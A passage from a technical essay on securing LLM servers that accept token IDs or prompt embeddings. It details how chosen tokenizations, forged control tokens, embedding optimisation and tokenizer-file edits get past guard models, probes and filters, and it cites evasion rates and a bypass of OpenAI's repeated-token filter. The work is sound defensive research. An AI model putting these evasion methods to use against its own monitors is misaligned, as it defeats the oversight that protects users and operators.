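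A disclosure shows that certain versions had a fault and usually that someone reproduced it, but not how many operators had enabled embedding input or were running an affected type of model. Attacks may also go unrecognised, because a crash caused by a malformed tensor looks much like one caused by an ordinary bug, and an operator whose software restarts the server automatically may never investigate.

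The number of published flaws is a poor guide to which server is safest. vLLM has a long list partly because researchers examine it and its maintainers publish advisories. SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face TGI and Ollama had not answered the Black Hat team's reports by the time of the talk, so a short list for any of them may only mean that its flaws have not been published.

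## Why text filters miss token and vector inputs

An operator who has repaired every fault in the serving software still has to decide which requests may reach the model. Input filters make that decision, and their developers usually test them on text. Suppose a guard model catches 95 per cent of harmful requests in such a test, and the operator then opens a token interface. The argument that the 95 per cent no longer applies has four premises:

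1. A filter's measured accuracy holds for text like the text in the test, as the filter's own tokenizer encodes it.
2. Token and embeddings interfaces admit inputs outside that set.
3. The model finds meaning in some of those inputs.
4. The model refuses harmful requests less reliably when they arrive in that form.

Therefore the measured accuracy does not tell the operator how well the filter protects the model on the new interface.

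The 95 per cent figure might still hold for token and vector inputs, but premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the test gives no reason to expect it. The other two premises determine how much harm a missed request could do. If the model could not read the unfamiliar inputs, a request that got past the filter would produce nonsense, and if the model refused as usual, the operator would have a second barrier.

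### How well the premises hold

If anything, premise 1 overstates how well filters work, because their accuracy can fall on ordinary text as well. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95 to 80 per cent produces no error message, and that operators rarely have correct labels in time to notice. One of Leong's classifiers, built on the small language model DeBERTa, scored 62 per cent of creative-writing prompts as unsafe, although they came from a collection meant to represent harmless traffic.

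Changing how a word splits into tokens can also mislead a filter. *Emoji Attack* (2024) tested four open judge models, which label other models' answers as safe or unsafe. Putting a space inside words shifted the token boundaries slightly and could make the models misjudge harmful text, an effect the paper calls token segmentation bias. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) respelled words by sound, which broke the words that signal danger into harmless-looking pieces. The attacked models still understood the requests, but commercial moderation services and filters that reject improbable text did not catch them.

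These attacks change the characters, so a filter at least receives the strange spelling. On a token interface, the attacker can change how the text is split into tokens without changing any characters.

Premise 2 is true by construction for interfaces that accept token IDs or embeddings directly. It is partly true for text interfaces, because many tokenizers convert typed control strings into reserved IDs after the filter has read the message.

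The evidence for premises 3 and 4 comes from the work on unusual splits described earlier, mostly on small open models. Premise 4 is the less certain of the two for large current models. Premise 3 has some indirect support from a comparison with the disguises that text users rely on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested two disguises that scattered a request across a long prompt and told the model to disguise its answer. They lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. Random splits reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's usual score by only a small fraction. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but an attacker who can choose the tokens probably loses less of the model's ability than one who has to garble the text.

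### Decoding the tokens first

The server can decode the IDs and give the filter the resulting text. In the toy vocabulary, the single ID 5 and the sequence 3, 2 both decode to "cat", so the filter would receive the same word either way.

Decoding a non-canonical tokenization would let the filter read the text a customer would otherwise have typed, so the filter's measured accuracy would apply as well as it does to any other text. But the model still receives the token IDs 3, 2, so decoding does not improve its refusals.

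In tests by Geh and colleagues, Llama Guard missed 3.27 per cent of the AdvBench requests in canonical form. The small Llama 3 model gave an extremely harmful answer, as judged by another language model, to 1.06 per cent of canonical requests and 23.65 per cent of requests in a chosen tokenization. If the guard's misses and the model's failures were independent, about 0.03 per cent of canonical attempts would succeed against both. With chosen tokenizations and a guard that reads decoded text, about 0.77 per cent would succeed, 22 times as many. The failures are probably not independent, since a mildly worded request is more likely to get past both. The calculation therefore only illustrates how a filter's ordinary misses matter more when the model behind it refuses less.

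Decoding helps less with control tokens. Many decoders can omit special tokens from their output, which removes a forged turn boundary from the text the filter reads. If the decoder keeps them, the filter receives the marker's characters, which are the same whether the model received the reserved ID or ordinary tokens. The instruction after the marker may also look harmless. A request to forward a file is dangerous mainly because of who appears to be making it, so a filter trained to recognise harmful subjects is unlikely to flag it.

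The decoded characters could also affect the guard model, which reads the customer's text inside its own chat template. If the guard uses the same turn markers as the protected model, and its tokenizer converts control strings into control tokens, as most do by default, a forged marker may end a turn in the guard's prompt too. Geh and colleagues tested guard models with unusual token splits and three text attacks, but not with forged turn markers, so how often this would work is unknown.

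A server can also corrupt text by decoding each token separately, which turns a character split between several tokens into replacement symbols. Geh and colleagues found 8,381 pairs of tokens that decode to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. The Llama 3 count makes the problem look larger than it is, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens involved. If all the incomplete pieces decode to the same replacement symbol, fewer than 800 of them would account for nearly every pair. The server can avoid this problem by joining the bytes of the whole sequence before decoding.

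Prompt embeddings have no token IDs to decode into text, and the nearest tokens are an unreliable guide to tuned vectors. If the server passes the filter an empty string, the result depends on how the code handles empty input. Leong found a similar problem with three commercial reasoning models used as safety monitors with a limit of 16 tokens. In 100 attempts each, the models used all 16 tokens before giving a verdict and returned no valid score, and the monitoring code treated the empty replies as a default score. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a monitor failure, and the same policy would suit a filter that receives no text.

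### Five things a filter can read

A filter may read the message as submitted, text decoded from the tokens, its own tokenization of that text, the exact IDs the model will receive, or the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute as they process the input). The table shows what the filter receives in each case when a customer uses a direct interface.

| What the filter reads | Non-canonical tokenization | Control tokens sent as IDs | Prompt embeddings |
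|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted text | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text decoded from the token IDs | The full wording, without the split | The marker's characters, or nothing if the decoder drops special tokens | Nothing, or a guess from the nearest tokens |
| Its own tokenization of that text | The wording, split in the filter's usual way | Ordinary pieces, or a control token of the filter's own | Nothing, or the same guess |
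| The model's exact token IDs | The split the model receives | The reserved ID | Nothing |
| The model's activations | The split's effect on the model | The marker's effect on the model | The vectors' effect on the model |

Keyword rules can work on characters, but guard models and other classifiers always tokenize text first. A classifier that receives decoded text therefore works from its own tokenization of that text.

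*Broken-Token* (2025) describes a filter that looks for a low number of characters per token. Text disguised with a cipher contains few familiar words, so the tokenizer breaks it into many short tokens. In the toy vocabulary, the canonical form of "catat" has two tokens for five characters, a ratio of 2.5. If a customer sends the same text as five single-letter tokens, the ratio is 1. A filter that counted the submitted IDs would detect the difference, but one that decoded the IDs and encoded the text again would get 2.5 and miss it.

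### Guard models that read the model's tokens

If decoding hides how the text was split into tokens, an operator might instead give the guard model the exact IDs. Geh and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard, which shares a tokenizer with Llama 3, and ShieldGemma, which shares one with Gemma 2. They gave each guard the tokenizations they had already chosen to make the matching chat model comply. A request got past the guard if the guard assigned it a probability of 50 per cent or less of being unsafe.

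The table shows the share of harmful requests that got past the guard. The canonical column also gives the share that would get past a guard that reads decoded text, because that guard would encode each request canonically.

| Guard model | Collection of requests | Canonical tokenization | Chosen tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AdvBench | 3.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama Guard | Malicious | 9.0% | 16.0% |
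| Llama Guard | Masterkey | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| ShieldGemma | AdvBench | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Malicious | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| ShieldGemma | Masterkey | 80.0% | 86.7% |

Llama Guard missed almost five times as many AdvBench requests with the chosen tokenizations as with the original ones. The increase on Masterkey is less certain because the percentages imply a set of only 45 requests, with misses rising from 15 to 25. ShieldGemma missed at least half of every collection even with the original tokens, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

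In a second test, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, chosen tokenizations lowered Llama Guard's average probability of "unsafe" on the harmful questions from 0.91 to 0.84. On the harmless questions the average rose only from 0.02 to 0.03, so an unusual split alone did little to raise the guard's score. By contrast, harmless questions averaged 0.95 inside the deceptive template of FFA, a known text attack. Llama Guard missed only 0.2 per cent of AdvBench requests in that template, but it seems to have responded to the template more than to the requests.

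A guard trained on canonical text therefore did worse on the model's exact tokens than it would have on decoded text. The gap might be wider for an attacker who prepared for the guard, since Geh and colleagues chose their tokenizations to influence the chat model alone. They consider this the more realistic attack, because an attacker gains nothing from an input that fools only the guard. Both guard models are now old, so the experiment does not show how a recent one would perform.

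### Filters with a different tokenizer

Many operators cannot pass the model's token IDs directly to a guard, because the two use different vocabularies. ID 5 stands for "cat" in the toy vocabulary and for something else, or nothing, in another. The operator has to decode the IDs into text first, and the guard's tokenizer may split that text very differently.

Leong compared DeBERTa's tokenizer with Llama Guard's on 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens. Llama Guard's tokenizer produced 1.73 times as many tokens for the same text on average, so a sequence of 20 tokens became about 35. The ratio is probably lower for ordinary prose, because random tokens make odd text.

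A mismatch of this size can matter when a filter has a length limit. If the filter's tokenizer produces 1.73 tokens for each of the model's, a 1,000-token limit covers only about 580 of the model's tokens, and a server that truncates the filter's input to fit leaves the rest unchecked. Leong's test program caused a similar problem by cutting every text at 1,000 characters, which removed the attack string from four of 22 examples before they reached any classifier.

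A mismatch might also help the defender, because an input tuned to mislead one classifier may not mislead another. Leong took 50 strings that made DeBERTa pass harmful prompts and gave the same prompts and strings to Llama Guard 3. None got past it, so the true success rate is below about 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Leong suggests that the different tokenizers explain this, since replacing one DeBERTa token moves the boundaries of several Llama Guard tokens. Leong did not test this explanation.

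Another of Leong's results makes the tokenizer explanation less convincing. Leong took 49 attacked prompts that got past DeBERTa and checked whether a second classifier's score disagreed strongly enough to raise an alarm. Llama Guard's score did so on 37 of the prompts, and the score of a moderation classifier from DeBERTa's own family did so on 46. A second classifier therefore need not belong to a different family to resist the attack, and it may resist simply because the attacker had not prepared for it.

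Attackers who can obtain a second classifier can prepare for it. Leong tuned strings against two versions of a larger DeBERTa classifier at once, and 6 of the 13 prompts that both had initially labelled unsafe then passed both. Anyone can download Llama Guard, so an operator who uses it unmodified cannot count on attackers being unprepared for it.

### Checking the final form

An old rule in software engineering is to convert an input into the form the program will use before checking it. A web server that checks an address for a forbidden file path before decoding its escape codes might accept an address whose escape codes spell out that path.

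A filter that reads submitted text breaks this rule, because the template, the tokenizer and the look-up all process the message afterwards, and its final form is the matrix X of vectors. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of how each stage of a language model system relies on the one before it, describes the tokenizer as a weak point. It warns that crafted inputs can create a mismatch between a string and its tokens, and that filters on token IDs or on text the server has already normalised may then miss forbidden content.

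The rule is harder to follow for a language model than for a web server. Once a web server has decoded an address, the address refers to the same file for both the check and the server. A guard model and a chat model can interpret the same token sequence differently because each was trained separately. In the experiment by Geh and colleagues, the guards did worse when they checked the final token IDs, so the check must also be able to interpret the form it reads.

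OpenAI's 2023 filter for repeated tokens shows that the rule a filter enforces also matters. In April of that year, researchers at Dropbox noticed that repeated character sequences could make OpenAI's chat models ignore instructions, and by October they had traced the effect to repeated tokens. In November, another team's paper showed that a single repeated token could make ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and reproduce passages from its training data. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that OpenAI began refusing prompts that repeated one token enough times.

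The filter appears to have matched repeated tokens rather than repeated words, which is the better choice against this attack. A word can be a single token when a space precedes it and several tokens when none does, so a rule about repeated words would have covered a different set of prompts. But the Dropbox researchers found that repeated two-token sequences got past the filter, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still produced text the researchers judged memorised. They told OpenAI on 24 January 2024, and five days later its models were refusing repeated pairs too.

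OpenAI's original filter blocked the attack in the published paper but not a close variant that exploited the same weakness. The researchers needed only text access to find this, but they could not confirm exactly what the filter checked because they observed it from outside.

### Filters that read activations

A filter that reads the protected model's activations does not need a second tokenizer, and it always has something to read. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers. In its simplest form it computes, at each token position t,

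pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b),

where hₜ is the list of activations at that position, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Two large developers published results for such probes in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to recognise conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training they averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd token could not make the probe flag a whole conversation. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In their example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly eight billion for a separate model with four billion weights.

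The full system runs the probe on every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of conversations to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. They found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight.

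The researchers also found that the probe's scores on attack attempts agreed less with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so averaging the probe's scores with an external classifier's caught more attacks than either did alone. This is encouraging for direct inputs, because classifiers that read text share a weakness there.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, now deployed in Gemini, that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rate fell further when the language model decided the roughly 8 per cent of cases where the probe was uncertain. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed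 the design. Known jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained difficult, and the new methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the filter.

Both teams evaluated their probes on written prompts, so the probes' advantage on token and vector inputs is still theoretical. Premise 1 also applies to probes, because a probe learns from canonical text which activations harmful requests produce. If an unusual token split produces different activations, the probe may miss the request even though it reads the model's internal state directly. A probe that does poorly on longer prompts could also do poorly on unfamiliar splits.

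Which layer a probe reads may matter. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, probes trained on normally spelled English also recognised unsafe requests in respelled prompts when they read the model's early and middle layers, but they stopped working in deeper layers. The results of Jain and colleagues on unusual splits are consistent with this, because different splits grew more alike in every layer except the last. A probe on the middle layers might therefore handle an unusual split better than one that relies on the final layers. Kramár and colleagues read a single middle layer. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer because using fewer let more attacks through, but they measured this on ordinary jailbreaks.

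Prompt embeddings are the harder test for a probe, because a customer who chooses every number in the input vectors can try to control the activations. An attacker could add the probe's score to the loss when optimising the vectors, to search for an input that makes the model comply while keeping the score low. This requires the probe's weights, which an operator can keep secret even when the model is public. The attacker could train a substitute probe on a private copy of the model, but neither team studied whether vectors tuned against a substitute would also evade the real one.

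An operator can also check the answer, which is usually text whatever form the prompt took. Work by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that checking the answer alone is not enough. Their previous system checked prompts and answers with separate classifiers, and attackers learned to make the model disguise its answers, for example by giving chemicals harmless names that only the prompt explained. A classifier that read each answer together with its prompt let through two serious attacks in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. That is roughly half the rate, though the counts are small and the two systems protected different models.

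If a prompt arrived as embeddings, a classifier of this improved kind could read the answer but not the prompt that gives it context. For a suspicious conversation, the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 weights the probe's score at 55 per cent and the external classifier's at 45 per cent. On a server that accepted vectors, nearly half of the final score would therefore come from a classifier that had read only the answer.

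## Checking inputs at the token level

A server that accepts token IDs can run the round-trip test on every request before the filter reads it. A sequence that passes is the one the tokenizer produces for its text, so a text filter and a guard model that reads the IDs receive the same information. The operator no longer has to choose between sending the guard retokenized input, which hides an unusual split, and sending it the original IDs, which can make it misclassify the input.

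The pseudocode below shows the order in which the test and the simpler checks run. E and D are the encoder and decoder, N is the number of entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and R is the set of control tokens that the caller may not write.

```
check(request):
    if the request contains vectors:
        if the caller is not trusted: refuse
        send the vectors to the model, check the output, and stop

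    v = the submitted token IDs
    if any ID in v is not a whole number from 0 to N − 1: refuse
    if any ID in v belongs to R: refuse

    text = D(v)
    if text contains an incomplete character: refuse
    w = E(text), with the parsing of control strings off
    if any ID in w belongs to R: refuse
    if w ≠ v and the policy is "reject": refuse
    if w ≠ v and the policy is "re-encode": log v and w, and tell the caller

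    if the filter judges w harmful: refuse
    place w in the server's template and send it to the model
```

The range check comes early because the decoder has no text for an ID outside the vocabulary. N has to be the number of tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary, not the number of rows in the embedding matrix, which is often larger.

R needs to include more than the tokens labelled "special", because many tool and reasoning markers lack that label. Yang and colleagues count eight control tokens in the template of Qwen3.8-27B, six of them without the label. An operator can find these tokens as they did, by running test conversations through the template, but should also add the image placeholders, which a test conversation may not contain.

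The parsing setting matters because a caller can spell out a turn marker in ordinary tokens. Those tokens pass the first two checks and decode to the marker's characters. An encoder with default settings would then convert the characters into the reserved ID, so the server would turn a weak forgery into a real turn marker. An encoder like the one in nameless tokenization avoids this. The second comparison with R catches a misconfigured encoder.

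### Five inputs

The table follows five inputs through the checks, using the toy vocabulary, where N is 8 and R contains 6 and 7.

| Input | Range | Control tokens | Re-encoded as | Policy "reject" | Policy "re-encode" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" as 5 | Pass | Pass | 5 | Model receives 5 | Model receives 5 |
| "cat" split as 3, 2 | Pass | Pass | 5 | Refused | Model receives 5 |
| 5, 7, 4, with an assistant marker in the middle | Pass | Fail | – | Refused | Refused |
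| 9 | Fail | – | – | Refused | Refused |
| Prompt embeddings | – | – | – | Refused unless the caller is trusted | Refused unless the caller is trusted |

The third row assumes that the caller supplies only the content of a message. On an endpoint like Wafer's, the caller supplies the whole prompt and has to include control tokens for a chat model to answer properly. The operator can't refuse these tokens, but can cut the prompt at each one and run the round-trip test on the tokens in between, which still removes unusual splits. The customer is then responsible for the turn boundaries. A customer who also writes the system prompt gains little by forging a turn, but their tokenizer has to keep control strings in web pages and e-mails from becoming reserved IDs.

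### How often a model's own output fails

A customer who continues a conversation sends the model's earlier answers back to the server, and those answers aren't always canonical. Chatzi and colleagues found non-canonical sequences in 5 to 29 per cent of outputs on German tasks. Dong and Qin found far fewer in English arithmetic (*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, 2026). They sampled eight answers to each of 256 prompts from four models, then decoded and re-encoded every answer. The table gives the share of answers whose tokens changed.

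| Model | Three-digit addition | School word problems | Word problems in the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The high rates come from a model with only half a billion weights. Even for that model, few tokens were affected. Changed answers differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and no setting had more than 0.08 per cent of its tokens in the changed stretches. In 201 of the 274 stretches, the encoder merged tokens that the model had generated separately. Dong and Qin left out answers that stopped in the middle of a character, which the server's check would also refuse, so the real failure rates are slightly higher.

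Small failure rates add up when a customer replays a long task. If each answer fails independently 0.39 per cent of the time, a conversation with 50 answers has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5.18 per cent, the chance is 93 per cent. An agent's turns may fail at different rates from answers to word problems, so these figures only show that an operator can't treat every failure as an attack.

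Joining separately encoded pieces also causes a few differences from the tokens produced by encoding the whole text at once. *ProRL Agent* (2026), a system for training agents, keeps the original IDs of earlier answers and encodes only the new messages. Dong and Qin checked 8,564 places where a calculator's output directly follows the model's text, and encoding both parts together changed the tokens at 19 of them. In all 19, the encoder merged an equals sign with the decimal point or minus sign that began the result.

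An operator could instead stop the model from producing non-canonical sequences. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, do this by setting the probability of any token that would make the sequence non-canonical to zero and rescaling the others. They prove that this cannot worsen the model's average fit to canonical text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of bits needed to predict a passage of Wikipedia text fell from 248.2 to 245.8, and on a second collection it stayed at 161.5. They did not test chat or tool use. A trainer would also have to apply the same restriction when computing probabilities.

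Vieira and colleagues make this fast by testing only neighbouring pairs of tokens, but this sometimes gives the wrong result because tokenizers split text into chunks before merging. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, encodes two line breaks as two tokens if a word follows but as one token at the end of a text, so the two-token pair is canonical in the first case but not the second. Vieira and colleagues added a list of exceptions, which occasionally lets a non-canonical pair through. An input check should use the full test, since an attacker could look for such pairs. The full test takes little compute compared with running the model, and a text interface encodes every request anyway.

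An honest customer's prompt can also fail the test if the customer cuts it off just after the line breaks, even though the tokenizer produced every token in it.

### Rejecting or re-encoding

Both policies keep unusual splits from reaching the model. For the requests in Geh and colleagues' main experiment, re-encoding would have restored the exact canonical tokens, and therefore the much lower scores of the canonical requests. An attacker could still reword the request, as any customer who sends text can.

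Rejecting the input lets the caller know what happened. However, if a conversation contains an unusual token split that the model generated, the customer can continue only by re-encoding the text, which produces the same sequence the server could have used. Re-encoding on the server is therefore more useful for ordinary customers.

Decoding token IDs to text and re-encoding them can slow the server and change the model's input. Servers usually store the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them if the next prompt starts with the same tokens. If re-encoding changes a token, the server has to recompute everything from that point on. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that ordinary text usually survives decoding and re-encoding, so this caching still works. The paper also describes a control token that leaked into an answer's text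 and came back in the next prompt as ordinary tokens, so the model's input no longer exactly matched its earlier output.

Re-encoding can also make a prompt longer. GPT-2's tokenizer turns the two tokens "Th" and "inging" into the three tokens "T", "hing" and "ing". A server should therefore apply its length limit after re-encoding.

Reinforcement learning is the strongest reason to preserve exact token IDs. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide to training agents, gives the rule "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". If a server silently replaces the IDs 3, 2 with 5, the trainer's records no longer match what the model read. According to vLLM, the usual correction, which reweights each token by how much more or less likely the current model makes it, does not work here because the two sequences contain different tokens.

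The extent of the damage is less clear. Dong and Qin split about one token in 25 in answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, leaving the text and reward unchanged, and compared the resulting weight update with the update from the original tokens. The two differed by 0.556 times as much as updates from two unrelated batches of answers. But one token in 25 is 50 times the highest rate they found in natural output. They also compared pairs of complete training runs, one on the original tokens and one with a tenth of the tokens split. The run on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, with an average lead of 1.6 percentage points of accuracy (95 per cent interval −1.2 to 3.8). Using the exact IDs is sound in principle, but nobody has yet shown that re-encoding at natural rates makes a trained model worse.

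A server can satisfy both groups if it stores the token IDs the model generated. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system in which the agent exchanges ordinary messages with the server. The server saves the prompt and output IDs after each answer and overrides any token IDs the agent sends. This design is meant to make training accurate, but it also prevents callers from choosing how text is split into tokens. The model's own unusual token sequences stay intact because the server doesn't have to encode them again.

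*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related way of matching old answers to new prompts. They trained a model with 122 billion weights on computer terminal tasks that could take more than 300 tool calls. When re-encoding changed an earlier answer, their software compared the decoded texts and kept the original IDs if the texts matched. In a run of 1,402 samples, none of the tokens that the model learned from had changed. A public server could make the same comparison when a caller returns an earlier answer and, if the texts match, use its stored IDs in place of whatever the caller sent.

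The server must also be able to add a tool's result without rebuilding the earlier part of the prompt. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families and found that 18 allow this. The exception was Qwen3, whose template removes an empty reasoning block when a tool result follows it. A one-line change fixed this.

The best arrangement for a public endpoint seems to be to use stored IDs for the model's own answers, re-encode everything else, and return the changed IDs to the caller, as vLLM can already do on request. An operator that doesn't keep conversations could instead sign the model's answers so that it can recognise them when they come back. Under either arrangement, a user might still persuade the model to write a request in an unusual token split and then replay that answer, but the model would have to comply, and most model output is tokenized canonically.

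### Counting characters per token

The round-trip test cannot detect text that a customer disguised before tokenization, because the tokenizer encodes a cipher canonically too. *Broken-Token*, by two researchers at the software company JFrog, addresses this case with its filter for texts that have few characters per token. The researchers took 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each in five ways: as binary digits, in Base64 (a standard encoding of data as letters and digits), with a shifted alphabet, backwards, and with digits in place of some letters. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated the originals from the disguised versions.

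| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each of the other four disguises | Accuracy, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The paper does not report separate rates for missed disguises and false positives, but its table allows an estimate. Each comparison used the same ordinary prompts, and four very different disguises produced identical accuracy. This is probably because the filter caught every prompt in those four groups and all the errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. If so, the false positive rate is about 0.4 per cent for Llama 3.2, 0.8 per cent for Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, and 1.2 per cent for Gemma 3. The filter would have missed between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of the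 reversed prompts. These rates also reproduce the accuracy figures for all prompts together.

One false alarm per hundred prompts is a lot for a service with millions of users, and the rate could be higher in practice. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same data. They also labelled every disguised prompt as an attack, although developers paste Base64 into chats for ordinary reasons. Chinese and Arabic text has so few characters per token that the filter can't distinguish it from a cipher. To fix this, the researchers add a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which breaks such characters into several pieces and so shows that the text isn't in the Latin alphabet. They did not test disguised text in those languages.

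The filter works on texts as short as about three tokens. For prompts that mix ordinary and disguised text, the researchers propose checking a few tokens at a time. They give an example of this but do not measure how well it works.

None of these tests used non-canonical token IDs, and the average number of characters per token detects them poorly. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokenizer encodes a 613-character English passage as 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. An attacker could split those into as many as 209 tokens without the average falling below the threshold of 2.92, whereas the round-trip test would detect even one extra split. Such statistics are therefore more useful for detecting disguised text, on both text and token interfaces, than for detecting unusual splits.

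### The tokenizer file

All the checks so far rely on the tokenizer being the one the model was trained with. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* points out that the tokenizer is usually a plain text file that anyone with write access can edit, whereas model weights are much harder to alter deliberately. Hundreds of models derived from the same original may also share one tokenizer.

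NVIDIA's example uses BERT, an older language model whose tokenizer gives "deny" the ID 9772 and "allow" the ID 3499. If an attacker edits the tokenizer file so that "deny" also has the ID 3499, the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" reaches the model as "allow all unauthorized users". The same kind of edit can make the user see "allow" when the model outputs "deny".

The round-trip test can't detect a careful version of this edit. Suppose someone swaps two entries in the toy vocabulary, so that "cat" becomes 4 and "at" becomes 5. The encoder turns "cat" into 4 and the decoder turns 4 back into "cat", so the sequence passes the test and the filter receives "cat". The model's weights have not changed, so it still treats 4 as "at". The test misses the swap because it compares the tokenizer only with itself. An edited file could also give an ordinary word the ID of a turn marker, and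 a list of control tokens taken from the same file might then be wrong.

NVIDIA describes the requirement as a one-to-one match between strings and IDs. That works for single entries in BERT's vocabulary, but some unaltered tokenizers have two IDs for the same letter, so a duplicate doesn't prove tampering. A more reliable check is to compare the tokenizer file's cryptographic hash with the one recorded when the operator first approved the tokenizer. This would also detect a swap that leaves no duplicates.

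NVIDIA advises verifying the tokenizer file at runtime, because an attacker may change it after an earlier inspection. A script could edit the file whenever a programming notebook starts, a compromised build process could replace it, or a changed setting could direct the server to another copy. The operator should store the file's fingerprint where the same attacker can't reach it. NVIDIA also recommends logging more than the input and output strings, since those may look normal while the IDs are wrong. Attackers need write access to the server or to the files it downloads, so customers who only send requests can't carry out this attack. Someone with such access can often do worse, but an edit to a text file may be harder to notice than other attacks.

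### When the input is vectors

Prompt embeddings have no token IDs to check and no text to re-encode. The server can verify the tensor's format, and current releases of vLLM include patches for the memory faults described earlier, but a well-formed tensor can still carry an attack. A server could replace each vector with the nearest row of the embedding matrix and then run the usual checks on the resulting IDs. However, this would produce wrong tokens for callers who alter their vectors for privacy, and other callers would get the same function as a token interface but with larger requests.

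The safest option is to keep embedding input off, as vLLM, NIM and Dynamo do by default. Operators who need it can restrict it to trusted callers. vLLM's launch flag applies to the whole server, so an operator with both trusted and untrusted callers should run a separate server for the trusted ones, or put a gateway in front that removes embeddings from all other requests.

A trusted caller may still pass on text from unvetted people. In a privacy service like the one Rafay describes, the customer's proxy is the last place where the prompt exists as text. An input filter has to run there, before the proxy converts the prompt, and the operator has to trust the customer not to disable it.

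The remaining option is to monitor the model's output or activations, within the limits already described. An operator who wants to investigate an incident later also has to store the vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt of 1,000 positions takes about 8 megabytes as vectors of 16-bit numbers, compared with 4 kilobytes as 32-bit token IDs.

### What servers and providers check today

The published rules for token interfaces mostly concern the format of a request. Wafer's documentation lists only format checks. It doesn't mention an upper limit, a list of forbidden control tokens or a round-trip test, though the server may run undocumented checks. vLLM can also reject IDs outside the vocabulary.

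Training systems have moved away from checking token IDs because they aim to preserve every one. *ProRL Agent* and *T1* send token IDs straight to the model server, which is reasonable when one organisation runs both ends and becomes risky only if the same endpoint is open to the public. *Miles v0.1* is the exception because its server decides how messages become tokens.

Tokenizer-level defences don't protect against callers who supply token IDs directly. Yang and colleagues state that their method for protecting control tokens does not cover this case. If an operator installs it on the chat interface but leaves a token endpoint open on the same server, only the chat interface is protected.
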